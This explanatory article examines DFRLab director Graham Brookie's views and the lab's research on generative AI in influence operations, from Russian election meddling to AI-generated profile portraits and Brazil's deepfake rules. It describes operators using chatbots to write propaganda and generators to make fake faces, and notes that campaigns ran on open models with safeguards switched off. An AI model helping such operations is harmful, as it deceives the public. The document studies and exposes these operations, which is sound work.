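# Graham Brookie on generative AI and the threat of AI-enabled disinformation

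## Graham Brookie, his lab and the terms of the debate

Graham Brookie is an American specialist in technology and national security. He runs the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, DC. The lab investigates influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape what a public believes or does, often for a hidden sponsor. Governments, political parties and commercial firms run these operations on social media and can now use generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data. Brookie has commented publicly on how much difference this software makes, and his colleagues have studied the question at greater length.

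### From the White House to the Atlantic Council

Brookie came to AI through security and strategic communications rather than computer science. He grew up in Durango, Colorado, took two degrees in political science and worked in the White House from 2012 to 2017, according to The Durango Herald's *Durango High School graduate leads laboratory exposing misinformation*. His longest job there was advising Lisa Monaco, President Barack Obama's assistant for homeland security and counterterrorism, whose post also covered cybersecurity and intelligence. He also worked on East Asia, the Middle East and North Africa at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. In his last government job, in strategic communications, he worked on digital strategy and the public record of Obama's foreign policy.

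Brookie joined the Atlantic Council in May 2017 as DFRLab's managing editor and later became the lab's director. As of November 2026, he is the council's vice president for technology programs and strategy and still the lab's senior director, according to both DFRLab's *Graham Brookie* and the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie*. As vice president, he also oversees the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Democracy + Tech Initiative and a new programme for training researchers and institutions. These duties probably help explain why most of the lab's research has other people's bylines.

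### How an investigation reaches a culprit

The Atlantic Council set up the lab in 2016 to analyse disinformation about Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and, as DFRLab puts it, "prove Russian presence through open source methods". Open source here means evidence that anyone can look up, such as social media posts, photographs, satellite images, and company and website registration records. The Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab* counts more than 1,000 investigations since then. Besides publishing research, DFRLab trains investigators in other countries and writes policy recommendations for governments and companies.

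A typical inquiry of this kind begins with a suspicious account, perhaps one that uses somebody else's photograph or posts about a single foreign policy dispute at all hours. The researcher then looks for other accounts that opened in the same week, repeat the same sentences, or link to the same obscure website. Any one match could be chance, but several independent matches across dozens of accounts are much harder to explain unless one operator controls them all. The researcher saves copies of the posts, because operators and platforms delete them, and publishes the evidence so others can check it.

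Naming the operator is a further step, and public evidence alone is often not enough for it. In 2024, DFRLab and other open-source researchers documented a network of suspicious accounts on X that were sending US politicians messages against UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. The researchers could show whom the accounts addressed and what they said. Meta and OpenAI then traced the network to an Israeli digital communications firm, and *The New York Times* found that the Israeli government had paid the firm. Andy Carvin of DFRLab describes the case in the lab's *a look back at 2024*, which he published in January 2025.

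Something similar happened during the 2020 US election. Voters received threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, on behalf of Donald Trump. An accompanying video purported to show the group's hackers forging postal ballots. Analysts at the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition that included DFRLab, found discrepancies that proved the video was fake. The "election system" under attack was a virtual machine, a simulated computer, hosted in Moldova. The analysts passed their findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, and CISA forwarded them to the FBI. US officials soon publicly attributed the campaign to Iran, and prosecutors later obtained indictments against two Iranians.

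Open-source work is therefore strongest at establishing who posted what and when, and which accounts belong together. It can also expose a forgery and, with help from platforms, journalists or the state, sometimes identify a sponsor. But even a complete record of ten thousand messages to voters does not show whether the messages changed anyone's mind, which is what most of the argument over AI and disinformation is about.

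The lab has some stated safeguards against overreach. SXSW's *Graham Brookie*, an early biography of its director, describes the lab as publishing "what it can prove, or disprove, in real-time". In 2024 the lab also built FIAT 2024, a public tracker of allegations of foreign interference in the US election, which recorded who had accused which country and on what evidence. It held more than 75 entries by the time of Carvin's review. Accusations of interference can also be political weapons, and the tracker lets readers see how strong the case for each one is.

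### The dispute over the Election Integrity Partnership

Some readers will distrust the lab's findings because it belonged to the coalition that examined the Proud Boys video. DFRLab (2020) announced that it had joined alongside research centres at Stanford and the University of Washington and the analysis firm Graphika. The partners said they would examine only content that might suppress voting, confuse people about procedures or delegitimise results without evidence. Claims about candidates' character or actions were outside that scope.

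In a November 2023 staff report, the House Judiciary Committee accused the government of working with universities to censor Americans, with the Election Integrity Partnership as a main channel. Its evidence included an email Brookie wrote about the new partnership on July 31, 2020, which Fox News presented as a description of CISA's role. The partnership had already responded to such accusations. It said that it reported posts to platforms when it believed they broke the platforms' rules, that the companies decided what to do, and that it sent nothing on CISA's behalf. It also said its own analysts first spotted 79 percent of the incidents it investigated. In the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*, a CISA spokesman likewise denied that the agency had founded, funded or managed the partnership.

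A lawsuit alleging censorship failed in court. Federal judge Terry Doughty dismissed it in the summer of 2026, as Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) reported, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 24. Renée DiResta (2026), in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, writes that Doughty found no standing (no legal right to sue), no jurisdiction and no evidence. She is a party to the case, so her summary is not neutral. A dismissal on standing does not settle the policy question of whether researchers should report posts to platforms while briefing a government agency. Both sides accept that the reports went to the platforms, but they disagree about whether this was research and public service or indirect censorship.

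The dispute matters more for judging the lab's motives and choice of targets in its work on AI than for judging whether two accounts published the same text on the same day, which a hostile reader can check.

### Terms

A deepfake shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and is made or substantially altered with generative AI. Much confusion in this field comes from using the word for anything false that involves a computer. Synthetic media is the wider class, covering any images, audio or video that generative AI made or substantially altered. A generated portrait of a woman who does not exist is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it misrepresents no real person. Cheapfakes need only ordinary editing, not AI. Someone might slow a video of a politician until the speech sounds slurred, or put an old photograph under a new caption. The Proud Boys video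 belongs to this older tradition of staged and doctored material.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive. People who share the same falsehood in good faith are spreading misinformation; The Durango Herald gives the example of a well-meaning aunt who reposts articles with wild claims. The difference is intent, so a post can change category as different people share it. Brookie told the newspaper that his lab avoids the phrase "fake news", which politicians had used to attack journalists.

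An inauthentic account hides or invents the identity of whoever runs it. A real person may run such an account, and a fully automated account may be openly labeled as automated. Influence operations commonly use inauthentic accounts, but they can also use paid commentators who post under their own names. They don't have to spread falsehoods, because a hidden sponsor can also influence people by carefully choosing accurate stories and repeating them often.

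The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fabricated. It does not require a successful fake, and it is easier to gain once everybody knows that convincing fakes exist. Brookie described the underlying worry during the COVID-19 pandemic, before chatbots and image generators were in wide public use. He told *The Durango Herald* that the challenge was a "perception that everything you see online might be fake", which he expected to erode trust in information and institutions. He was talking about online falsehood in general, not making a forecast about AI.

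### Production, reach and impact

In public discussion of AI and disinformation, people tend to conflate how much content an operation produces, how many people see it (reach), and how much it changes their opinions or behaviour (impact). A large volume of content is weak evidence of reach, and reach is weak evidence of impact.

Generative AI has most clearly changed how influence campaigns are produced. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, has used it to produce articles. She concludes that the technology can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, though their effect on public opinion remains in question.

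A Russia-linked operation from 2026 used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, but its posts reached few people. The institute had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear, as Jessica Brandt described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A fake of this sort relies mostly on text and other people's reputations, and needs no doctored video. Brandt still treats the infrastructure as a sign of advancing technique. A reasonable argument for that view is that when each attempt takes few resources, an operator can make many, and one success may make up for all the failures. The counter-argument is that audiences have limited attention, and making articles easier to produce does not in itself attract readers.

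Reach is harder to establish from outside the platforms. Public counters show likes, shares and sometimes views, but the platforms hold fuller records, and operators can inflate the visible figures by using inauthentic accounts to like and share one another's posts. A large total may also come mostly from people who already agreed with the message.

Impact is even harder to measure. A researcher would need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not, or to question the same people before and after they saw it. Election results are a poor substitute. In his review of 2024, Carvin noted that the pro-Western side won in Moldova despite an enormous Russian effort, and that an organised Telegram campaign preceded the sudden rise of a little-known Romanian candidate on TikTok. The Russian effort may still have narrowed the margin in Moldova. The Telegram campaign could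 have caused the Romanian candidate's rise, but posts and dates alone cannot show how many Romanians it won over.

The same caution applies to reassuring verdicts. Carvin judged that talk of AI undermining elections had been "overstated" and that the cases his colleagues saw in Europe, South Africa and Brazil "didn't move the needle" as some observers had feared. He had watched many campaigns closely and his opinion is informed, but it is a claim about impact, and his review includes no measurement of voters to support it. Companies that catch such operations have begun to assess their impact separately from the content the operators made. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, does this for one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

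### What Brookie has published himself

Brookie leads the lab, but his own published remarks on generative AI are few and come mostly from the 2024 US election. The recent pieces listed in his DFRLab biography are an explainer on Russian interference from September 2024, a guide to the TikTok ban from January 2025 and a set of reactions to a presidential address from March 2025. None has AI in its title, and he co-wrote all three, the last two with a group of Atlantic Council experts. Colleagues wrote the lab's longer studies of AI, which cover generated faces, deepfakes and the risks to the 2024 election, so those findings, like Carvin's verdict, should not be taken as Brookie's opinions. His most direct treatment of an influence operation is the September 2024 explainer, which he wrote with Dina Sadek after US agencies moved against a Russian effort to sway the presidential vote.

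## Russia's operations against the 2024 US election

On September 4, 2024, two months before the presidential election, several US agencies acted against Russian efforts to sway it. The Justice Department seized 32 internet domains belonging to Doppelganger, a network of counterfeit news sites. It also announced the indictment of two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over a separate scheme to pay for political videos by well-known online commentators. The Treasury sanctioned ten people and two organisations, and the State Department restricted visas and offered rewards for information. Brookie and Sadek examined the case in DFRLab's *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election*, working mainly from the Justice Department's 277-page affidavit.

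### Counterfeit news sites

Doppelganger has operated since at least 2022. Its operators imitate established news sites and put the copies at addresses that a hurried reader could mistake for the real ones, such as fox-news.in. Thomas Rid, who teaches strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, told a Lawfare podcast that a copy looked exactly like *The Washington Post* or Germany's *Bild*. The operators planted only one story on it, and the links to other stories led to the genuine outlet. According to the affidavit, the Presidential Administration of Russia directed the Russian contractors behind the sites, including the Social Design Agency.

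A counterfeit site has no regular readers, so the operators must bring people to it. *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections*, a DFRLab paper by Roman Osadchuk and Eto Buziashvili, explains how they do this. On X, some accounts write large numbers of similar but not identical posts. Others repost these as replies to politicians, celebrities and meme accounts, whose followers may see them. The link in the posts takes visitors in the United States through intermediate addresses to the counterfeit site, while everyone else gets a blank page. On Facebook, the operators bought adverts through accounts that they used only once. When researchers first exposed the network in Europe, Meta estimated that the operators had spent $105,000 on advertising.

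According to the affidavit, the operators used generative AI to write pro-Russian articles for sites that posed as American news outlets. A language model would also be well suited to producing hundreds of slightly different posts. But researchers were already exposing Doppelganger before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. The operation's copied layouts, lookalike addresses and reply accounts don't require generative AI. Better text might persuade a few more people to click, but the operators still have to get the links to readers.

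### Sixteen million views

Prosecutors allege that the two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, ran a $10 million scheme to covertly spread Russian messaging to Americans. A Tennessee company, which journalists soon identified as Tenet Media, published nearly 2,000 videos that drew more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. Tenet's six listed commentators, who included Benny Johnson, Tim Pool and Dave Rubin, had a combined 6.8 million followers on X. Some of them had heard that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. Commentators have described themselves as victims of the scheme, but Tenet's founders referred to their client in private messages as "the Russians".

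Sixteen million views is an average of about 8,000 per video. If the whole $10 million went into the videos, each cost about $5,000, or just over 60 cents per YouTube view. A few popular videos may have raised the average, with hardly anyone watching many of the others. View counts also measure playbacks rather than people, so someone who watched 50 of the videos added 50 views, and they don't measure whether viewers were persuaded.

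Most viewers probably followed the commentators already and shared much of their outlook. When the indictment came out, the six posted to distance themselves from the allegations, and those posts drew more than 11 million views in under two weeks. Platforms count views of posts and videos differently, so the two totals are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the audience was following the commentators rather than RT. A researcher could isolate the effect of Russia's money only by knowing what the commentators would have said without it. The money may have paid for extra videos, a different slant on Ukraine, or opinions they would have aired anyway.

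The scheme relied on paid people with familiar faces and loyal followings, which software could not have supplied, and no part of it depended on generative AI.

### What Brookie concluded

Brookie first assessed the operations on the day of the announcement, in the Atlantic Council's *The US just accused Russia of meddling in the 2024 election*. He acknowledged that some of the efforts had won "millions of views" but saw "little evidence" that Russia had succeeded in "directly changing many hearts or minds". His statement does not mention AI, and it leaves open the possibility that Russia changed a few minds, or many indirectly. His colleague Mark Scott saw the same 16 million views as a warning and argued that outside groups need greater powers to track covert operations. They can both be right, because a large audience is a good reason to investigate an operation even when nobody can show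 that it persuaded anyone.

The explainer with Sadek followed on September 17, and in it Brookie comes closest to explaining what generative AI does for an influence operation. They wrote that it could help operators make "more culturally attuned or engageable content more quickly". Culturally attuned content uses the idioms and references of its audience. Foreign operators often lack these, and clumsy English has exposed many who posed as Americans. Brookie and Sadek then quoted OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from May 30, 2024, which covered Doppelganger. OpenAI had concluded that these operations did not appear to have gained "meaningfully increased audience engagement or reach" from its services.

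They also warned against inferring too much from the number of operations that governments and researchers uncover. Exposing operations regularly is a sign of resilience, they wrote, but measuring their impact would require "substantially more and different data on public opinion".

By election day, Brookie had broadened his assessment to include China and Iran as well as Russia, and to cover effects on behaviour. The Atlantic Council's *What to know about foreign meddling in the US election* (2024) reported his view that the high volume of foreign efforts did not appear to have significantly changed Americans' opinions or behaviour. This is the Council's paraphrase, published before the votes were counted.

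### How well the reasoning holds

There is little evidence that the operations persuaded voters, but polls could miss a small effect. Suppose, generously, that each of Tenet's 16 million YouTube views came from a different American voter, and that a hypothetical one in a thousand of them switched candidates as a result. That would be 16,000 changed votes out of more than 150 million, or about 0.01 percent. A typical poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of around three percentage points, so it could not detect that shift. Those votes would be unlikely to change a result if they were scattered across fifty states, but the 2020 margins in Arizona and Georgia were each smaller than 16,000.

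Brookie's November finding of no significant impact is hard to reconcile with his September warning that measuring impact takes far more data on public opinion, because the Council's article contains no such data. He could reasonably say only that nobody had demonstrated a large effect. There are good reasons to expect a small one, chiefly that the material mostly reached people who were already sympathetic, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

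"Hearts and minds" may also be too narrow a test. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, with other researchers, tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that DFRLab had also described in 2024. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces the study by arguing that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. People may search for a rumour without believing it. Searching is still behaviour, so a measured rise in searches would count against Brookie's November verdict but not his September one.

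Brookie's judgments about impact covered whole campaigns, so they do not show how much AI contributed. A campaign can fail even though AI made it cheaper and better written, or succeed for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Tenet scheme might have done. The OpenAI finding that he and Sadek quoted does try to isolate AI's effect, but it covers only that company's services and concerns reach and engagement rather than opinion. It also dates from five months before the vote.

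Some synthetic media did reach large audiences after that. In DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election*, Sadek and Max Rizzuto describe the best-known case, an AI-generated video of a man falsely accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential nominee, of sexual abuse. Millions of people viewed such content about Walz, and US intelligence officials attributed it to Russian actors. The man whose name the video used told the Associated Press that it was an impersonation. AI replaced the actor that an operator would otherwise have needed. As with Tenet's videos, it is unclear whether this one lost Walz's ticket any votes. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from 2024 and argued that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes, and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed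 it.

### Influence, interference and a forecast

On election day, Brookie also forecast a "high likelihood" that foreign actors would "cross a serious threshold" after the vote, from influence to "direct interference". Influence, as he used the term, meant broad attempts to shape American opinion in a foreign state's interests, while interference meant trying to mobilise Americans to protest or even commit violence. A government has most reason to intervene when foreign actors move from the first to the second.

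His lab does not always define interference this way, so its statements may not be directly comparable. Its foreign interference tracker uses an Australian government definition that covers any foreign effort that is "coercive, corrupting, deceptive, or clandestine". Doppelganger and the Tenet scheme meet this definition because both were deceptive and clandestine. But in the September explainer, Brookie and Sadek called them traditional influence that had the potential to become interference. On election day, Brookie called them "two known Russian interference efforts".

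The Office of the Director of National Intelligence made a similar forecast in a memo it declassified on October 16, predicting that foreign actors would almost certainly amplify claims of election irregularities, especially if they disliked the result. The memo also cited earlier attempts to provoke Americans into action offline. Brookie had assumed in his forecast that the losing side would contest the result, but Kamala Harris conceded the day after the vote. Congress certified Donald Trump's victory on January 6, 2025, without a repeat of the violence of 2021.

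Brookie had predicted only attempts, and a failed attempt to start a protest could easily escape public notice. His forecast therefore remains unconfirmed, though the calm aftermath gives it no support. Russian actors had arguably crossed a serious threshold before the polls closed. Emerson Brooking, Brookie's colleague at the lab, said on election day that they had tried to shut individual polling places with fake bomb threats. Such attempts to stop people voting are interference in the ordinary sense, and they do not require AI.

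### Scoring the accusations

DFRLab launched the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker on October 23, 2024, with more than 40 cases. Each case is a public claim that a particular foreign actor was behind an operation. To qualify, a claim had to be new, concern mainly digital activity, and relate to the 2024 election. Routine publishing by state media did not count. A claim by a current or former president could qualify as newsworthy regardless of the evidence, so the tracker counts notable accusations rather than proven operations. Almost half of the initial entries came from US government announcements or actions.

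The researchers gave each case two ratings. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 while a fellow at the lab, measures how far an operation's message spread.

| Category | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays on one platform, within the community where it started |
| 2 | It spreads beyond that community on one platform, or appears on several without spreading |
| 3 | It spreads on several platforms but does not reach mainstream media |
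| 4 | Mainstream media report it or embed the posts |
| 5 | Celebrities amplify or endorse it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

The scale mostly measures reach, and it gives more weight to the kind of reach than to the amount. An operation that hires celebrities, as the Tenet scheme did, can start near the top of the scale without persuading anybody. Category 6 doesn't fit this pattern well because, read literally, it includes a call for violence even if nobody sees it.

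The Attribution Score rates the accusation, not the operation. It consists of 18 statements, each worth one point if true. Five concern the accuser's credibility, such as whether it has a financial interest in the outcome. Three cover the objectivity of the wording, five the evidence and five its transparency. An accuser earns a point for information that only it could obtain, such as classified intelligence, and another if outsiders can replicate the finding from open sources. Intelligence agencies usually earn the first of these points more easily, and open-source researchers the second. A high score means an accusation is well made and well documented, but the score is not the probability that the accusation is true.

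Only one of the 18 statements deals with impact, and it covers only whether the accuser put engagement and impact in context. The tracker can therefore support the claim that accusations of foreign interference were numerous in 2024, but it can neither support nor contradict Brookie's claim that the operations changed little.

### OpenAI's findings since 2024

Brookie does not appear to have commented publicly on AI in influence operations in 2025 or 2026, so testing his position against later events means relying on other people's work. OpenAI still reports the operations it catches, and its October 2026 report seems at first to reverse the finding he quoted. The company rated Dark Clark, its name for a Russian operation in Latin America, at Category 5 on the Breakout Scale. Lautman (2026) noted in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*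 that OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level.

Dark Clark's operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. If schools did hold the events, the operation changed what they did as well as what the press reported. But OpenAI found that the operators exaggerated their successes to their superiors and took credit for things they had not done, so their account of the schools' response needs independent confirmation.

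ChatGPT played a modest part. The operators used it mainly to write those reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also had it draft fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. The operation's front, a research centre, published mostly original work by Latin American employees who seem not to have known that they worked for Russians. As with Tenet, much of the operation's credibility came from real people. OpenAI said the operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

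An Iranian operation in the same report is better evidence that AI can help influence operations. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the operators write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This is the "culturally attuned" content Brookie and Sadek had in mind, and this time it probably did help an operation reach readers.

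The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. Since the same operators used the same software for both, the articles probably did better because editors passed them on to established audiences, which the comments lacked. OpenAI also found that, across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

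Research from outside OpenAI supports its findings about production. Sadek, Brookie's co-author in 2024, returned to the subject at the analysis firm Graphika. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found increases in the speed and scale of production in the cases they studied, whereas researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated and deceptive. DiResta's analysis of October 2026 is consistent with this finding. Brookie and Sadek's position of September 2024 has thus held up fairly well, though the Iranian articles suggest that OpenAI's early finding on reach no longer holds for every operation.

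OpenAI's evidence has two weaknesses. First, the company sells the product whose effects it is assessing, and it sometimes has a stake in the subject of the campaigns as well. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI needs those data centres. Second, OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so its records would never show operations built on other companies' models. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *The New York Times*, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built such campaigns on freely downloadable Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off. Hundreds of AI agents, programs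 that carry out tasks on their own, opened fake accounts and coordinated their posts with little human help. US officials and researchers considered the campaigns crude.

Chatbots may also affect opinion in a way the 2024 operations did not attempt. Doppelganger used AI to write articles, whereas a chatbot can answer an individual voter's objections. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Operators would still need to get voters into such conversations. However, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video during the 2026 midterms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

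## Generated faces and deepfakes in DFRLab's investigations

Brookie and Sadek's explainer gave only a sentence or two to how generative AI helps people who run influence operations. In May 2025, DFRLab's Ali Chenrose and Max Rizzuto described one use, portraits for inauthentic accounts, in more detail in *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*. "Ali Chenrose" is a pen name that the lab's contributors use for safety, according to DFRLab's *Ali Chenrose*, and may refer to more than one person.

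A profile picture makes a fake account look as if it belongs to a real person. Operators often steal photos of real people, but an investigator can trace the person in a stolen photo with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online. This doesn't work for a newly generated face because no earlier copies exist.

### How a generator makes a face

The first convincing AI-generated faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator estimates which images in a mixture of these pictures and real photographs are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. After many rounds, the generator's pictures look much like photographs. The generator then works without the discriminator, and each new list of random numbers produces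 a new face.

In 2019, ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com gave the public access to a GAN trained on faces. Visitors saw a random face each time they refreshed the page, but they could not ask for an older man or a different background. The faces also had recurring faults, such as lopsided glasses, odd earrings, misshapen collars and meaningless backgrounds. Researchers and journalists taught the public to look for these faults.

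A diffusion model, by contrast, is trained on captioned pictures to which software has added random noise. It learns to estimate the noise so that the software can remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image emerges. The user's written description, or prompt, guides each step. The model can therefore draw any subject it has learned about, while a GAN trained on faces is limited to faces.

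Chenrose and Rizzuto asked Midjourney, an image generator, for a picture of a DFRLab researcher. It drew someone in business clothes in front of a bank of screens. When they gave a similar prompt to ChatGPT-4o, a newer model that handles both text and images, it added the Atlantic Council's branding, typeface and colours.

This control lets an operator match a face to an invented biography and correct visible mistakes. Midjourney can draw symmetrical glasses, change the frames or remove the glasses. Anyone who follows the old advice to check the glasses may wrongly conclude that a generated portrait is real.

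### What the portraits did for four campaigns

In 2023, a network on X promoted Sultan Al Jaber, the oil executive who presided over COP28, that year's UN climate summit in the United Arab Emirates. The network used AI-generated portraits, some made with GANs and others apparently with newer models. Several showed women posing in front of landmarks in nearly identical compositions. Chenrose and Rizzuto tried a fill-in-the-blank prompt for a woman of a given nationality in front of a monument, and the models tended to place her in her own country. So one reusable prompt could have produced a whole set of portraits.

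They give no evidence that the accounts changed anyone's view of the summit. The Guardian's *Fake social media posts defend UAE presidency of vital climate summit* reported at least 100 fake accounts and 30,000 tweets, possibly from a different network, but these figures measure output rather than audience.

In Moldova, fake Facebook accounts attacked the pro-European government and promoted the pro-Russian party of Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman. The May 2025 study describes this as an advertising campaign that used portraits from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator. But the original investigation, DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook campaign promoted pro-Russian Shor Party messaging in Moldova* (2023), treats the fake accounts and the adverts separately. It found 138 fake accounts that had no friends and posted identical comments. Only some had DALL-E 2 portraits, on which the tool's watermark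 was still visible. At least fifteen anonymous pages spent about $27,000 on the adverts, which reached millions of people. The lab called the two efforts only potentially related, so the adverts' reach does not show how much effect the AI portraits had.

STOIC, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the Israeli campaign against UNRWA that Carvin described. The campaign also targeted Canadians with anti-Muslim messages through an invented non-profit. In *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024), DFRLab counted more than fifty X accounts with probable GAN portraits. Six of them shared faces with one another, and a Facebook account called "Lia Reed" still had the ThisPersonDoesNotExist label on its picture.

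Chenrose and Rizzuto describe more than 100 accounts with portraits made by diffusion models, in an operation "likely tied to the same group". At least one of the accounts they picture, a supposed Atlanta Falcons fan, also appears in DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024). That investigation covers more than fifty accounts, many of which accused Qatar of funding campus protests. Fourteen claimed to be in Atlanta and used portraits of Black people, which shows how operators can choose faces to suit a claimed location. At least twelve promoted a website that STOIC had created, but Chenrose cautioned that the link to the firm's earlier network was difficult to prove. The attribution to STOIC is therefore firmer for the accounts with older GAN faces than for those with more realistic ones.

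The realistic portraits brought no visible success. The network's two main hashtags received 289 and 66 mentions in April and May 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) rated STOIC's wider operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale and found little if any engagement from outside its own accounts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) traced 510 Facebook accounts to the operation, but its pages had only about 500 followers. Real users often replied to its comments by calling them propaganda.

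The fourth campaign, which targeted Kenyans protesting against a finance bill in the summer of 2024, used AI-generated illustrations as well as portraits. Accounts on X posted generated pictures of protesters with Russian flags, to suggest that Moscow had paid them, and of protesters of the same sex kissing. Chenrose and Rizzuto doubted that the pictures were meant to pass as photographs. They worked more like political cartoons, so a better detector would not have made them less effective.

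DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) linked at least 29 of the accounts to commercial campaigns associated with Twiva, a Kenyan marketing firm, which did not respond to the lab's questions. The network's hashtags typically faded after two days, and hashtags from the government's opponents received far more engagement. President William Ruto withdrew the bill. The protesters also used AI. Mwaura's *Digital Ruptures* describes their use of satire and deepfake videos against the government.

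### Three faces and a possible fourth account

Similar faces can help an investigator find undiscovered accounts. Suppose three X accounts have portraits of what looks like the same man, with small changes in pose and clothes. Midjourney produces four pictures at a time, so if the operator made the portraits in one batch and used all four, a fourth account exists. The investigator can look for it among accounts that resemble the first three in other ways. Chenrose and Rizzuto made this inference about the STOIC-linked portraits, where some characters appeared on fewer than four accounts.

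The fourth account may not exist, though, because the operator may have discarded the last picture or saved it for later. There could equally be more than four accounts, since Midjourney can make further variations of a picture. That the operator used Midjourney is also a guess, based on the look of the portraits, and another generator may produce a different number of pictures at a time.

Matching faces do not prove that accounts have the same operator. Two accounts in the Kenyan network had copied AI-generated faces from public image collections, where unrelated people could find the same pictures. An investigator needs several independent matches, and a shared face is only one of them.

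### Brazil's 2024 local elections

In Brazil, the lab could study deepfakes of real politicians under rules written to stop them. In February 2024, the country's Superior Electoral Court required campaigns to label AI-made or AI-edited material and to name the tool they had used. The rules, quoted in DFRLab's *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* (2024), also banned campaigns from using deepfakes to harm or favour a candidacy, "even with authorization" from the person shown. A candidate whose campaign broke the ban could lose their place on the ballot. The rules did not cover people unconnected to a campaign, who remained subject to ordinary civil and criminal law.

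Beatriz Farrugia then monitored the municipal elections from May 1 to October 27. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) reports 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes of local candidates, in 67 cities. They included 48 videos and 17 audio clips, and were found most often on WhatsApp. Twenty-seven contained accusations that a candidate had committed a crime or other misconduct. Another ten imitated journalists or news reports, including the anchor of Brazil's most-watched news programme.

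Farrugia had no reliable way to scan the platforms directly for synthetic media. She searched websites and social media for the Portuguese terms for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence", and examined 290 public WhatsApp groups and 815 official profiles of candidates and would-be candidates. Keyword searches find a deepfake only after someone has called it one. They miss any fake that fooled everyone who saw it or stayed in private chats.

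They also pick up false alarms. In the city of Gravataí, two politicians complained of a "deepfake" that showed them as clowns, and a judge ordered its removal. A second judge found that it was only a "crude montage", or cheapfake. Other candidates dismissed damaging recordings as deepfakes without proving it, which may be an example of the liar's dividend. The lab could not obtain the original material for about a fifth of the 78 cases. The total therefore shows that the ban did not end the practice, but not how common deepfakes were or whether the ban reduced them.

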